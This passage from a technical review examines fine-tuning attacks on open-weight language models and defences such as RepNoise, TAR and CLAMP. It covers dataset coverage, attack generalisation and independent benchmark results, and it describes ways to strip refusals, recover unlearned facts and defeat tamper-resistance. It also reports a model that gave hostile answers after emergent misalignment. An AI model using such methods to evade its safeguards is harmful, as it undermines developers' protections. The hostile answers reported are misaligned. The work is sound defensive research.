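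Judgements of harm vary between cultures too. Ji and colleagues warn that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of views behind the labels. Their guidelines put encouraging people to join demonstrations in the same category as arson and street shootings. A developer in another country might not want its model to resist learning answers that encourage people to demonstrate.

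### The quality of the labels and answers

The published figures on the quality of BeaverTails labels come from Ji and colleagues' own checks. In the larger release, workers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time. Two people labelling at random in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time, so the labels are informative, but a fair number must be wrong or debatable. In an earlier release of 30,207 pairs, only one worker labelled each pair, although a quality-control team reviewed the labels. Researchers still use this release. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* takes its harmful BeaverTails examples from it.

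Some answers that are correctly labeled unsafe would be no use to a criminal. The guidelines count a pair as unsafe if a user asks the chatbot to talk dirty and it replies only "Sure!" Ji and colleagues also print an example in which Alpaca-7B answers a question about stealing from a grocery store by recommending careful planning, distracting the employees and wearing inconspicuous clothes. The answer complies with the request, but a thief would learn almost nothing from it. Answers in the first release average 61 words, too few for detailed technical instructions.

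A defender could use the helpfulness rankings in BeaverTails to discard the least detailed answers. Workers ranked the answers to each question by helpfulness as well as safety, with instructions to prefer a more detailed and practicable answer even when the question was about planning a crime. But they agreed on the helpfulness rankings only 62.39% of the time, and they were instructed to ignore whether an answer was correct, so the top-ranked answer may be detailed but wrong.

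RepNoise and Booster can train on vague answers, but these leave out most of the quantities, materials and steps that a better-informed attacker would use. How much this weakens a defence probably varies by topic. A small model can write realistic insults and hate speech because the offensive words are the harm, whereas the harm from malware or chemistry answers depends on whether the instructions work.

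Collecting more examples with an automatic filter could make the problem worse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples and compared several ways to judge its answers to HEx-PHI. GPT-4 gave 91.8% of the answers the highest harm score. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.3%, and two other toxicity detectors flagged less than 3% each. These three tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language and miss much of the material on malware, physical harm and deception. A defender who used them to select examples would get many examples of abuse but very few of technical help.

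### How many defences depend on the same data

Huang and colleagues name a harmful dataset for nearly every defence in their survey. They list BeaverTails for 7 of the 11 alignment-stage defences and 4 of the 17 that act during fine-tuning. One of the 11 protects an image generator, so BeaverTails is listed for 7 of the 10 that protect language models.

The survey does not define this column, and the entries refer to different things. For RepNoise and Booster, BeaverTails was the source of both the defence set and the attack set. Vaccine and T-Vaccine try to make refusals withstand small disturbances to the model's activations. They train only on refusals, so their entries cannot refer to a defence set. The entry for RSN-Tune is GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems used in its experiments as harmless fine-tuning data. The figure of 7 is therefore the number of teams that used BeaverTails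 somewhere in their experiments. Fewer teams trained a defence on its harmful answers.

The shared data can also affect the scoring. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues measured harmfulness with a classifier that Ji and colleagues had trained on BeaverTails. When the defence set, the attack set and the classifier all come from one dataset, its gaps are hard to notice. If the dataset has few competent answers about malware, the defender doesn't train against them, the simulated attacker doesn't use them, and the classifier has been trained on few examples of them.

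Datasets with different names can share sources. BeaverTails and HEx-PHI both took questions from Ganguli and colleagues' collection, so some of their questions may come from the same conversations. Such reuse has become more common. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their examples from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. A researcher needs to trace where a second dataset's questions came from before treating it as a new source.

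### Material that defenders cannot hold or obtain

Some gaps in these datasets would remain even if researchers had more time and money. Many countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, and some apply similar laws to written material. A developer would need legal advice before collecting or generating such text, even to train a defence. Moral and practical objections would remain where this is legal, because someone would have to read and label the examples, and anyone who obtained the set could misuse it.

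This limit affects a defence set more than a test, because a person or model would have to write the defence set's answers as well as its requests. HEx-PHI no longer contains even requests about child abuse, and BeaverTails has relatively few examples of it. Defenders therefore have few examples of child sexual exploitation, although it is among the most common subjects of harmful requests in the conversations that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* draws on.

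The main obstacle to covering classified weapons information is access, because governments restrict it to people with clearance. Most developers therefore cannot get accurate examples or judge whether a model's answer is correct. A developer with clearance could not publish the defence set, so outside researchers could not check what it covered. Public text on related subjects can fill part of the gap, as the biology passages did for TAR, but a developer without clearance still cannot compare it directly with the classified material.

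Licences also restrict how these datasets can be used. Ji and colleagues released BeaverTails under terms that prohibit commercial use, and Röttger and colleagues counted 15 datasets with such licences. A company that wants to use BeaverTails to train a commercial model to resist fine-tuning attacks may need permission or have to build its own set. If it builds its own, academic results with BeaverTails are weaker evidence of how well its model would be protected.

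## Experiments that withhold a kind of harm or change the dataset

No defence set covers every harmful example, so a defender needs to know what happens when an attacker trains on examples the set lacks. Researchers can test this by leaving one kind of harm out of the defence set and then attacking with it, or by taking the attack set from a different dataset. In 2024 Rosati and colleagues ran both tests using RepNoise on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

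### Categories withheld from BeaverTails

For the first test, they withheld five kinds of harm from BeaverTails while training the defence, then attacked the model with 1,000 examples of each kind. Their description leaves open whether they withheld all five at once or trained a separate defence for each. For comparison, they also split BeaverTails at random, with 5,000 examples for the defence and 5,000 others for the attack. The table gives harmfulness scores after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the lowest and highest of three learning rates.

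| Attack set | Undefended, lowest rate | RepNoise, lowest rate | Undefended, highest rate | RepNoise, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Toxic language | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Random half | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

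At the middle rate, the undefended model scored between 0.75 and 0.81, and the defended one never exceeded 0.12. The defence worked about as well against withheld kinds of harm as against new examples of familiar kinds.

The zeros for sexually explicit material may mean that the attacked model no longer produced fluent text. The original Llama 2 model scored 0.05 before any attack, so the attacked model apparently became less harmful than the original. In other RepNoise tests, Rosati and colleagues found that scores this low often came from models that had lost their fluency.

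These results also come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. RepNoise is very sensitive to the seed. In a separate check with two other seeds, attacks with 1,000 BeaverTails examples at the highest rate gave scores of 0.11 and 0.79. With 10,000 examples, the defence failed with both seeds, at 0.75 and 0.77. (The paper elsewhere describes one of these seeds more favourably.) A repeat of the withheld-category test might therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the categories.

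### Changing the dataset to HEx-PHI

HEx-PHI contains harmful questions similar to those in BeaverTails, but they come from different sources, have a different format and include topics such as malware. Because HEx-PHI has no answers, Rosati and colleagues generated refusals with the original Llama 2 chat model and harmful answers with a copy they had already fine-tuned on BeaverTails. They checked both sets by hand.

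They then attacked the BeaverTails-trained defence with 100 HEx-PHI pairs, going through them 25 times, which is only about 50 updates at a batch size of 64. The harmfulness score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 BeaverTails pairs.

Changing the dataset may not have weakened the defence by the full gap between 0.06 and 0.74, because some of that gap could exist because HEx-PHI makes a stronger attack set. Rosati and colleagues give no undefended score for either version of the 25-pass attack. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that a 100-example BeaverTails attack, with settings taken from Qi and colleagues' earlier work, raised the undefended model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. The BeaverTails attack in the HEx-PHI experiment may have been just as weak, in which case an undefended model might also have scored about 0.06.

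The failure still matters because a small attack broke a defence that had withstood 10,000 BeaverTails examples in the main experiments, where the defender and attacker used the same samples. The attack's harmful answers came from a model trained on BeaverTails, so they probably resembled the answers in the defence set. New questions may therefore have been enough to break the defence.

Rosati and colleagues next continued the defence training on the other 230 HEx-PHI questions. After one pass, the attack with the original 100 questions reached only 0.01. They take this as evidence that RepNoise works only when the defence samples come from the attacker's domain.

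The repair needed only 230 examples, which is encouraging for a defender who can guess which dataset an attacker will use. However, it also added training time and used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times that of the original defence. A fair control would have trained the model on 230 more BeaverTails pairs at the same rate and then attacked it with HEx-PHI. It would also help to know whether the repaired model still resisted BeaverTails, and whether its answers were fluent after the attack, since the score of 0.01 is again below the starting point.

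### Changing the task to toxic text continuation

A larger change is to attack with a different task from the one used to train the defence. Rosati and colleagues used 351 examples from a toxicity test in which the model must continue an offensive fragment of text. Toxic continuations are abusive or profane, whereas many harmful answers in BeaverTails are politely written advice. They trained one defended model on each dataset, then attacked each model with each dataset.

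| Attack set and learning rate | No defence | Defence trained on toxic continuation | Defence trained on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuation, before attack | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Toxic continuation, lowest rate | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Toxic continuation, middle rate | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Toxic continuation, highest rate | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| BeaverTails, before attack | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
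| BeaverTails, lowest rate | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| BeaverTails, middle rate | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| BeaverTails, highest rate | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The scores for toxic continuation come from Perspective, an automatic rating tool for abusive comments, and those for BeaverTails come from a classifier of harmful answers. The scores can therefore be compared within each half of the table but not between the halves.

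The BeaverTails defence did almost nothing against stronger attacks with toxic text. Against the weakest attack, the defended model scored 0.63, worse than the undefended model's 0.40. This is more serious than a failure to generalise, because a developer who added the defence would have made one kind of attack easier. Rosati and colleagues do not explain this result, and because their method varies so much with the seed, it needs repeating before anyone bases a theory on it.

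Protection in the other direction was better but faded as the attack grew stronger. The model defended with toxic text completely resisted the BeaverTails attack at the lowest learning rate, but at the highest it scored 0.64, not far below the undefended model. Testing only the lowest learning rate would have made generalisation from toxic text to harmful questions look excellent.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that defenders must collect examples from every domain they want to protect. They don't consider poor performance in a completely new domain surprising or a major limitation, because neural networks generally have this problem. It is a greater concern for a defender facing an unknown attacker, who can choose a domain the examples don't cover.

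Rosati and colleagues also tried an attack with almost no harmful content, using the 10 examples from Qi and colleagues that train a model to be absolutely obedient. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the attack raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 4.2 and a RepNoise model's score from 1.03 to 3.4. They describe this as a successful defence, but 3.4 is still far above the RepNoise model's starting score.

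### Why a withheld category is a weak test

If a defender removes every privacy question from BeaverTails, the remaining examples still have a lot in common with the ones removed. Most of the questions come from the same few collections, and people wrote them to provoke a chatbot. Alpaca-7B wrote all the answers, and its way of complying, such as opening with "Here are some tips", hardly changes between pickpocketing and stealing someone's password. An attacker who brings a new dataset can change all these features at once.

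The categories also overlap, so to withhold the privacy category properly, a researcher has to remove every example with that label, including those whose main category is different. Even then, the defender's and attacker's data may share questions, because answers to the same question can have different labels.

The scoring also depends on BeaverTails, because Rosati and colleagues trained their harmfulness classifier on it and tested the attacked models with 300 of its questions.

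They did check the classifier on answers from their main experiment by having a version of GPT-4o grade the same answers from 1 to 5. An attacked model scored 4.27 without RepNoise and 1.81 with it. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The difference between defended and undefended models is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of the classifier. But the answers were to BeaverTails questions, so this check doesn't cover other datasets.

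It isn't clear which shared feature matters most. If the defence mainly taught the model to resist Alpaca's style of answer, it should have worked fairly well on the HEx-PHI pairs, whose answers came from a model trained to imitate that style. It failed on them, which suggests that the questions matter too. A better test would change one feature at a time, for example by keeping the HEx-PHI questions and having several models answer each one.

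### TAR with new data

Tamirisa and colleagues trained separate TAR defences for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and attacked each in its own subject. After the attacks, the chemistry model answered 27.1% of questions correctly and the cybersecurity model 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Undefended models scored 47.8% and 46.4%. Like the earlier biology results, these show that the method works when the defender has data for the subject, but not whether a defence trained on biology also protects chemistry.

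Tamirisa and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how far the defence extends. When they fine-tuned the biology-defended model on harmless economics text, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biology accuracy barely changed. The chemistry-defended model also learned economics. Developers want honest users to be able to adapt the model to harmless subjects, but this result also means that the defence does not interfere much with training on a distant subject. A stronger test might give a different result, because the learning rate was at most a tenth of the rate used in 24 of the 26 biology attacks. Chemistry is closer to biology than economics is, so some protection might carry over from the biology defence to chemistry, but honest chemists might then also find the model harder to train.

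Two of the 26 attacks in the biology tests used a different dataset, a collection of almost 600,000 passages that the defender had not seen. Tamirisa and colleagues include these two attacks in their claim that TAR is more robust than earlier methods.

The average accuracy of 35.2% after the biology attacks can't confirm that TAR resists attacks with unseen text, however, because 20 of the 26 attacks used the cell-biology collection from the defence set. If both attacks with unseen text had completely restored the model's knowledge, to the undefended model's 70.5%, the average would still be 35.2% if the other 24 attacks averaged 32.3%. The better evidence for TAR is that the attacker's loss on unseen biology text stayed high for hundreds of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't obtain an unseen dataset of similar quality for chemistry or cybersecurity, so those results don't test data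 from a new source.

The refusal version of TAR faced a bigger change of dataset. It was trained on HH-RLHF, and the attacker used ToxicDPO, a set of 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful instructions. In this test, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. There was no matching attack with HH-RLHF examples, so it is unclear whether TAR lost protection when the data changed or had little to begin with.

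Tamirisa and colleagues ran the same attacks on a RepNoise model. Harmful requests succeeded 18.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 74.5% afterwards. As in the HEx-PHI result, the defence failed against a dataset it had not used. But the RepNoise model was built on Llama 2 and the ordinary refusal model on Llama 3, so we can't tell from these figures how much RepNoise contributed.

They also attacked a model protected by circuit breaking, a related method that pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions. It is designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this model was the most resistant in the comparison, with only 1.4% of harmful requests succeeding. After fine-tuning, 84.8% succeeded, the highest rate of any model. Circuit breaking was not designed to withstand changes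 to the parameters, so this failure can't be attributed to the change of dataset. It does show that a model's resistance to new prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to new training.

### How far attacks spread

The attacker's training data must generalise too, because a person who fine-tunes a model on instructions for theft may also want it to help with malware. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, which Gong, Ran and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2025, reports how well such generalisation works with very little data.

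They made three attack sets from harmful questions with answers written by Alpaca. Each set had 10 examples on a single topic: illegal activity, hate speech or physical harm. (The last two names are likely readings of abbreviations.) They fine-tuned three chat models on each set and tested them with 50 questions from StrongREJECT, leaving out questions on the topic used for training. The table gives the rise in the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The mixed set also had 10 examples, and its figures cover all the test questions.

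| Attack set | Llama 2 | Beaver | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | +60.8 | +34.6 | +28.0 |
| Hate speech | +68.4 | +25.0 | +30.1 |
| Physical harm | +52.9 | +38.8 | +20.5 |
| Mixed topics | +88.7 | +38.7 | +24.7 |
| *Success rate before the attack* | *2.0%* | *40.0%* | *64.0%* |

Llama 2 gives the clearest result because it refused nearly everything at first. Ten examples about one kind of harm made it comply with more than half of the requests about other kinds. Compliance rose less for Beaver and Mistral, partly because they refused fewer requests to begin with. Mistral's compliance rate started at 64%, so it could rise by 36 points at most.

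Gong and colleagues conclude that single-topic sets work less well than mixed ones. This is true of Llama 2, but with Mistral two of the three single-topic sets did better than the mixed set. The test had only 50 questions, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one set is better than another.

This is probably because refusing harmful requests depends partly on a process that is the same for every topic. Another attack by Gong and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 2 until its internal activations on harmful questions resembled those on everyday questions, without using any harmful answers. With 30 harmful questions and 60 harmless ones, the attack's success rate rose to 83.3%. The model could already produce the answers, so the attack only had to stop it from treating the questions as harmful. A defence dataset of harmful answers contains no examples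 of this kind of attack.

#### Across languages

Poppi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples in a single language can also weaken a model's refusals in other languages. This fits the idea of a shared way of refusing, which the model would use in any language.

Other attacks transfer between languages less reliably. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier work reported that, in larger models, backdoors planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found that the transfer failed entirely. For a backdoor to transfer, the model has to connect the trigger with the bad behaviour in a language it was not attacked in, which is harder than no longer refusing.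 The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding about refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that every fine-tuning attack spreads between languages.

#### From insecure code to other behaviour

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider spread. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

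This differs from the attacks by Gong and colleagues because the model gives bad answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues also found that this model behaved differently from models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, so their result doesn't show that insecure code removes refusals well. It matters for coverage because a defender who collects only harmful questions and answers would not have this code in the defence set.

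#### Recovering facts the attacker doesn't have

Unlearning is training that tries to make a model lose particular knowledge, so an attacker wants to recover facts as well as get the model to cooperate. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether an attacker who has some of the supposedly unlearned facts can fine-tune the model on them to recover others. They then asked the model about other facts from the same collection, which nobody could have worked out from those used in fine-tuning.

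This recovered 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy on facts it had learned during its original training. The fine-tuning data did not contain the answers, so the model must still have held most of them. Fine-tuning seems to have undone a general suppression, much as 10 examples on one topic undid refusals on other topics.

An attacker may therefore be able to recover a dangerous fact by training the model on easier facts from the same subject, provided that the model once knew the dangerous one. A defence set with only the most dangerous facts would not represent this attack. TAR's simulated attackers come closer to it, because they train on one part of a subject while the defender measures the effect on another, but both parts come from the same dataset.

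### Do attacks generalise more widely than defences?

Ten examples about hate speech removed most of Llama 2's refusals on other topics, whereas thousands of BeaverTails pairs failed to protect it from 100 HEx-PHI pairs. These results seem to favour the attacker, but the comparison isn't fair, because the attack had to generalise to other topics and the defence to another dataset.

Dividing the effect on new data by the effect on familiar data allows a rough comparison of these results. In Llama 2, single-topic attacks raised compliance on other topics by 60% to 77% as much as the mixed set raised it overall. In the RepNoise tests at the middle learning rate, the BeaverTails defence reduced the score after a toxic-text attack by 0.09, while the defence trained on toxic text reduced it by 0.69. The BeaverTails defence therefore gave 13% as much protection, and only 5% as much at the highest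 rate. Against BeaverTails attacks, the defence trained on toxic text gave 48% as much protection as the BeaverTails defence at the middle rate and 16% as much at the highest.

These percentages suggest that attacks generalise further than the defence, but the defence was tested across tasks and the attacks only across topics. When the topic changed and the dataset stayed the same, RepNoise generalised at least as well as the attacks. Its reductions for the withheld categories were close to its reduction for the random half of BeaverTails, which would put the share near 100%. But the defence had an advantage because it trained on several other categories, while the attacker had only one.

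The earlier toy calculation gives a reason to expect some advantage for the attacker. In it, c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two sets of harmful examples. If the gradients have equal lengths, a small training step on one set lowers the loss on the other by c times as much as the same step on that other set would. A defence that blocks the gradient of one set removes only c² of the attacker's progress on the other. With c = 0.5, 50% of the attack carries over but only 25% of the defence does, and with c = 0.3, the shares are 30% and 9%.

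This is only an illustration, with the same limits as the toy calculation. It shows how an attack can spread further than a defense even when the overlap between the datasets is the same for both, because the attacker gains from any movement in a shared direction while the defender has to block the other directions as well.

An attacker who wants to remove refusals also needs only one dataset that works, while a defender has to withstand all of them. Even if attacks and defences carried over equally well on average, the attacker could pick the dataset that the defence handles worst.

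The evidence so far suggests that attacks probably generalise more widely when the dataset changes, at least for refusals and for RepNoise. It does not establish this for changes of topic alone or for defences in general. TAR's results on unseen biology text may be an exception, although the attacker there stayed within the subject the defender had chosen.

A matched comparison would use one model and at least two datasets that cover the same topics but have questions written by different people and answers written by different models. For each topic and dataset, the researchers would train a defence and run an attack, using the same number of examples for both. They would then test every defence against every attack, and measure how far each attack on the undefended model spread to the other topics and datasets. Comparing results within a dataset with those across datasets would separate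 the effect of the topic from that of the source.

Such an experiment would need an undefended score for every attack, which the HEx-PHI test lacks. It would also need several seeds and learning rates, since RepNoise can look excellent or useless depending on either. The harmfulness judge should not have been trained on any of the datasets, and the researchers should check that low scores come from refusals rather than incoherent text. Four topics from each of two datasets make eight sets, and testing eight defences against eight attacks takes 64 runs for a single seed and learning rate. With three seeds and three learning rates, it takes 576.

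## Independent tests with data the defender did not choose

In the experiments above, RepNoise and TAR were tested against attacks their own designers chose. Another team can use different data, or keep the same data and change how the attacker trains. A defence that fails when only the data change had a defence set that lacked coverage. But if it fails on familiar data because the attacker trained faster or for longer, adding more kinds of harm to the set would probably not have helped.

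Li and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time, mostly with models that generate or classify images. Their main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image generator, and treated imitating an artist's style as the unwanted skill. They tested two defences, IMMA and CLAMP, which alter the model before release so that later fine-tuning on a chosen style works poorly. Chris Thomas, a member of the team, also helped develop CLAMP, so the CLAMP tests aren't independent, although developers have little reason to exaggerate their own method's failures.

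### New images and new captions

The similarity gap ratio, which IMMA's designers introduced, compares the same attack on two models:

SGR = 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ is how well the original model performs the unwanted task after the attack, and U₁ is how well the defended model performs it. If the original reaches 0.8 and the defended model 0.6, the ratio is 25%. At zero the defence has no effect, and below zero the defended model performs the task better than the original. For artists' styles, Li and colleagues calculate the ratio with three automatic measures of similarity to reference pictures and average the results. The three results can differ widely. For IMMA tested on Van Gogh's style, they were 3.6%, 27.9% and 21.4%.

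In the plain attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model on 20 pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a caption that names the artist. The table gives the mean ratio over five artists for this attack and several variations.

| Attacker's change | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Pictures from a different generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions that describe the style without naming the artist | 9.1 | 23.6 |
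| Random noise added to the pictures | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Noise chosen using the defended model | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| New pictures, new captions and chosen noise together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate three times as high | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Rescaled starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Every change to the data weakened both defences for all five artists. The most striking case was IMMA with the illustrator Kelly McKernan, where the combined changes lowered the ratio from 23.57 to -1.53. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.57, so the negative ratio is more safely read as a loss of protection than as a sign that the defence helped the attacker. CLAMP's ratio for the same artist fell only from 37.18 to 31.92.

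The attacker's new pictures were fairly similar to the defender's, since both sets were machine-made imitations of the artist. The new ones came from a later Stable Diffusion model given the same caption. Scans of real paintings would have differed more from the defender's data, but this test doesn't show how much more protection would have been lost.

IMMA's protection depended more on the captions in the attacker's training data than on the pictures, and Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the defended model's weights. IMMA had amplified the model's response to the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names. The defence apparently interfered with training that mentioned the name, so an attacker who described the brushwork and colours instead avoided much of it.

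A defender who expects this could train with more varied captions. Li and colleagues tried five captions per artist instead of one, but the mean ratio under the name-free attack was 8.8, no better than the 9.1 with a single caption. All five captions contained the artist's name and varied only the wording around it, a variation IMMA already handled. The result shows that a larger set can fail to add useful coverage, but not whether name-free captions in the defence set would have helped.

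### Synthetic examples in the defence set

Li and colleagues also changed the defender's data while keeping the attack the same. They applied the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues to an image classifier, with three recognition tasks standing in for harmful ones. In one version the defender trained against real photographs, and in the other it had only the class names and used an image model to generate pictures of them.

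| Task | Defence set of real photographs | Defence set of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 20.99 | 6.71 |
| Flowers | 5.61 | -4.98 |
| Vehicles photographed by the public | 35.58 | 6.45 |

This test is closer to a real defender's position, since a company that can't obtain dangerous material may have to invent some. But the comparison makes generated data look worse than it may be, because the real photographs were the attacker's own training set, which gave the defender who used them the best possible coverage. Comparing generated pictures with other real photographs of the same cars and flowers would separate the effect of using synthetic data from the effect of not having the attacker's exact examples.

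### Changing the training but not the data

In the table of artists' styles, a tenfold increase in the learning rate weakened both defences the most, with the pictures and captions unchanged. It weakened IMMA more than all the data changes together. The original model learned the styles about equally well at either rate, so the ratios fell almost entirely because the defended models imitated the styles better.

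Li and colleagues trained the defence against the threefold increase in learning rate, but the mean ratios were 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, slightly worse than without the adjustment. Most of the protection was lost even though the defender knew the attacker's pictures, captions and learning rate, so better coverage can't fix this failure.

MIMA, a related method that protects several artists' styles at once, failed in the same way. Its mean ratio over four groups of artists was 20.8 under the plain attack, 8.2 with name-free captions and -5.3 at ten times the learning rate.

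An attacker can also get around the defences by rescaling some of a model's parameters before fine-tuning, which leaves its outputs the same but changes how fine-tuning moves it. This cut the ratio for CLAMP by two-thirds, even though the defender's examples were as relevant as before. The choice of optimiser also mattered for the condition-number method, which was designed to slow plain gradient descent. When Li and colleagues switched the attacker to Adam, the ratio fell from 35.58 to 10.09 on the public's vehicle photographs and from 5.61 to 0.93 on flowers.

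### The language-model results

Only an appendix of the study covers language models, and CLAMP is the only defence it includes. Li and colleagues applied CLAMP to three small chat models with about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters each. They split a single safety benchmark into 596 examples for the defence, 238 for the attack and 358 for scoring.

After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the defended models gave harmful answers to 0.56% to 4.81% of test requests, depending on the model and the judge. When the attacker added a short string of text, chosen with the help of the defended model, to each training request, the range rose to between 59.84% and 82.34%. Random strings picked with the same number of tries were much less effective.

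The rates of harmful answers under the ordinary attack are low partly because the attack is weak. For one of the three models, the defended version had a rate of 1.24% and a gap ratio of 79.55, which implies that the undefended version reached only about 6%. With the added string, the undefended version reached 57.76% and the defended version 59.84%. The string made fine-tuning far more effective on both versions and left CLAMP with no measurable advantage.

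The harmful questions and answers in all three sets came from the same benchmark, so the sets differ in form but not in subject. Li and colleagues did not attack a language model with an independently collected dataset. Their image results can't substitute for such a test, because a picture with a caption is a much simpler training example than a question with a long answer.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on language models. They cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defence in other people's tests withstood several hundred.

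Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had defended and released, including one with TAR and one with circuit breaking but none with RepNoise. They ran nine attacks on each model, eight of which fine-tuned it. For each of those eight, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings such as learning rate and number of steps. They reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the attempts that stayed within the limit on lost general ability described earlier. Some of the team had helped create two of the defences, CRL and LAT.

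Every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over the malicious attacks. The released CRL model scored 0.85, the same as the Llama 3 model it was built on. TAR did better, reducing the worst score by 0.12.

The attacks vary much more in form than in subject. Six of the eight fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 examples from one harmful corpus, which shares its lead author with BeaverTails. The other two used harmless text. Of the six, one used a machine translation into French, and three added fixed wording to the requests. The benchmark therefore demands a lot of a defence across training settings, but it is a weak test of whether the defence extends to new kinds of harm.

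The average scores for the different forms were also close. Adding one kind of fixed wording gave the highest average, 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful examples and 0.76 for the French translation. Most of these models had no special defence, so the figures show mainly that plain harmful data were already enough. The gap could still be larger for a model whose defence set is entirely in English.

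Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, applied each to three models and attacked the resulting models. Booster, CRL and two others left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen3. Booster's designers took its harmful examples from BeaverTails, which resembles the attack corpus, so a lack of familiar data is not the obvious explanation for its result.

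A further experiment points to the strength of the training instead. Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the data harmful, then searched for better defence settings against it. On Qwen3, the new settings lowered Booster's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama 3, they lowered it only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and of a simplified TAR still scored at least 0.82.

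The good result on Qwen3 suggests that Booster can help a fine-tuning service, but a publisher of open weights can't assume an attacker will stop after 64 steps.

Results from larger models with no special defence were no more reassuring. After fine-tuning on 64 examples from a different harmful dataset, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.86.

### Learning rate and seed

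*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison across learning rates. Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, so the paper's test of TAR is independent but its test of RepNoise is not. The team fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on 1,020 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, then tested them on 255 others. The table shows the mean number of fine-tuning steps, over three seeds, that each model needed to answer more than 60% correctly. The limit was 510 steps.

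| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

Both defences look very effective at the lowest learning rate, where TAR's accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At five times the lowest rate, RepNoise delayed the attacker by only about 10 steps. TAR made the attack take three to seven times as long at every rate above the lowest, but none of these attacks took more than a few hundred steps.

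The questions were the same in every column, so coverage can't explain the difference between columns. RepNoise's failures with other seeds on BeaverTails, the source of its defence set, similarly suggest that poor coverage isn't the only cause of failure.

Seeds can also change how strong other methods appear. GradDiff, which is meant to make a model forget hazardous material, lasted an average of 223 steps at the second-lowest rate, with a standard deviation of 248. These figures fit one run that reached the 510-step limit and two that failed after about 80 steps. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either result.

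The theory of gradient descent helps to explain why the learning rate matters so much. Let L be the largest rate at which the gradient can change as the parameters move, and let d be the distance from the starting parameters to a solution. A standard guarantee says that the gradient will fall below a small value ε after about

(L·d / ε)²

steps, with a step size of 1/L. Rosati and colleagues use this to identify what a defender could change. Increasing d is difficult because a pre-trained model already lies close to solutions for many tasks. Trapping the attacker in a bad solution is also difficult, since such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. That leaves L, which a defender has to *increase* so that the attacker must take smaller steps.

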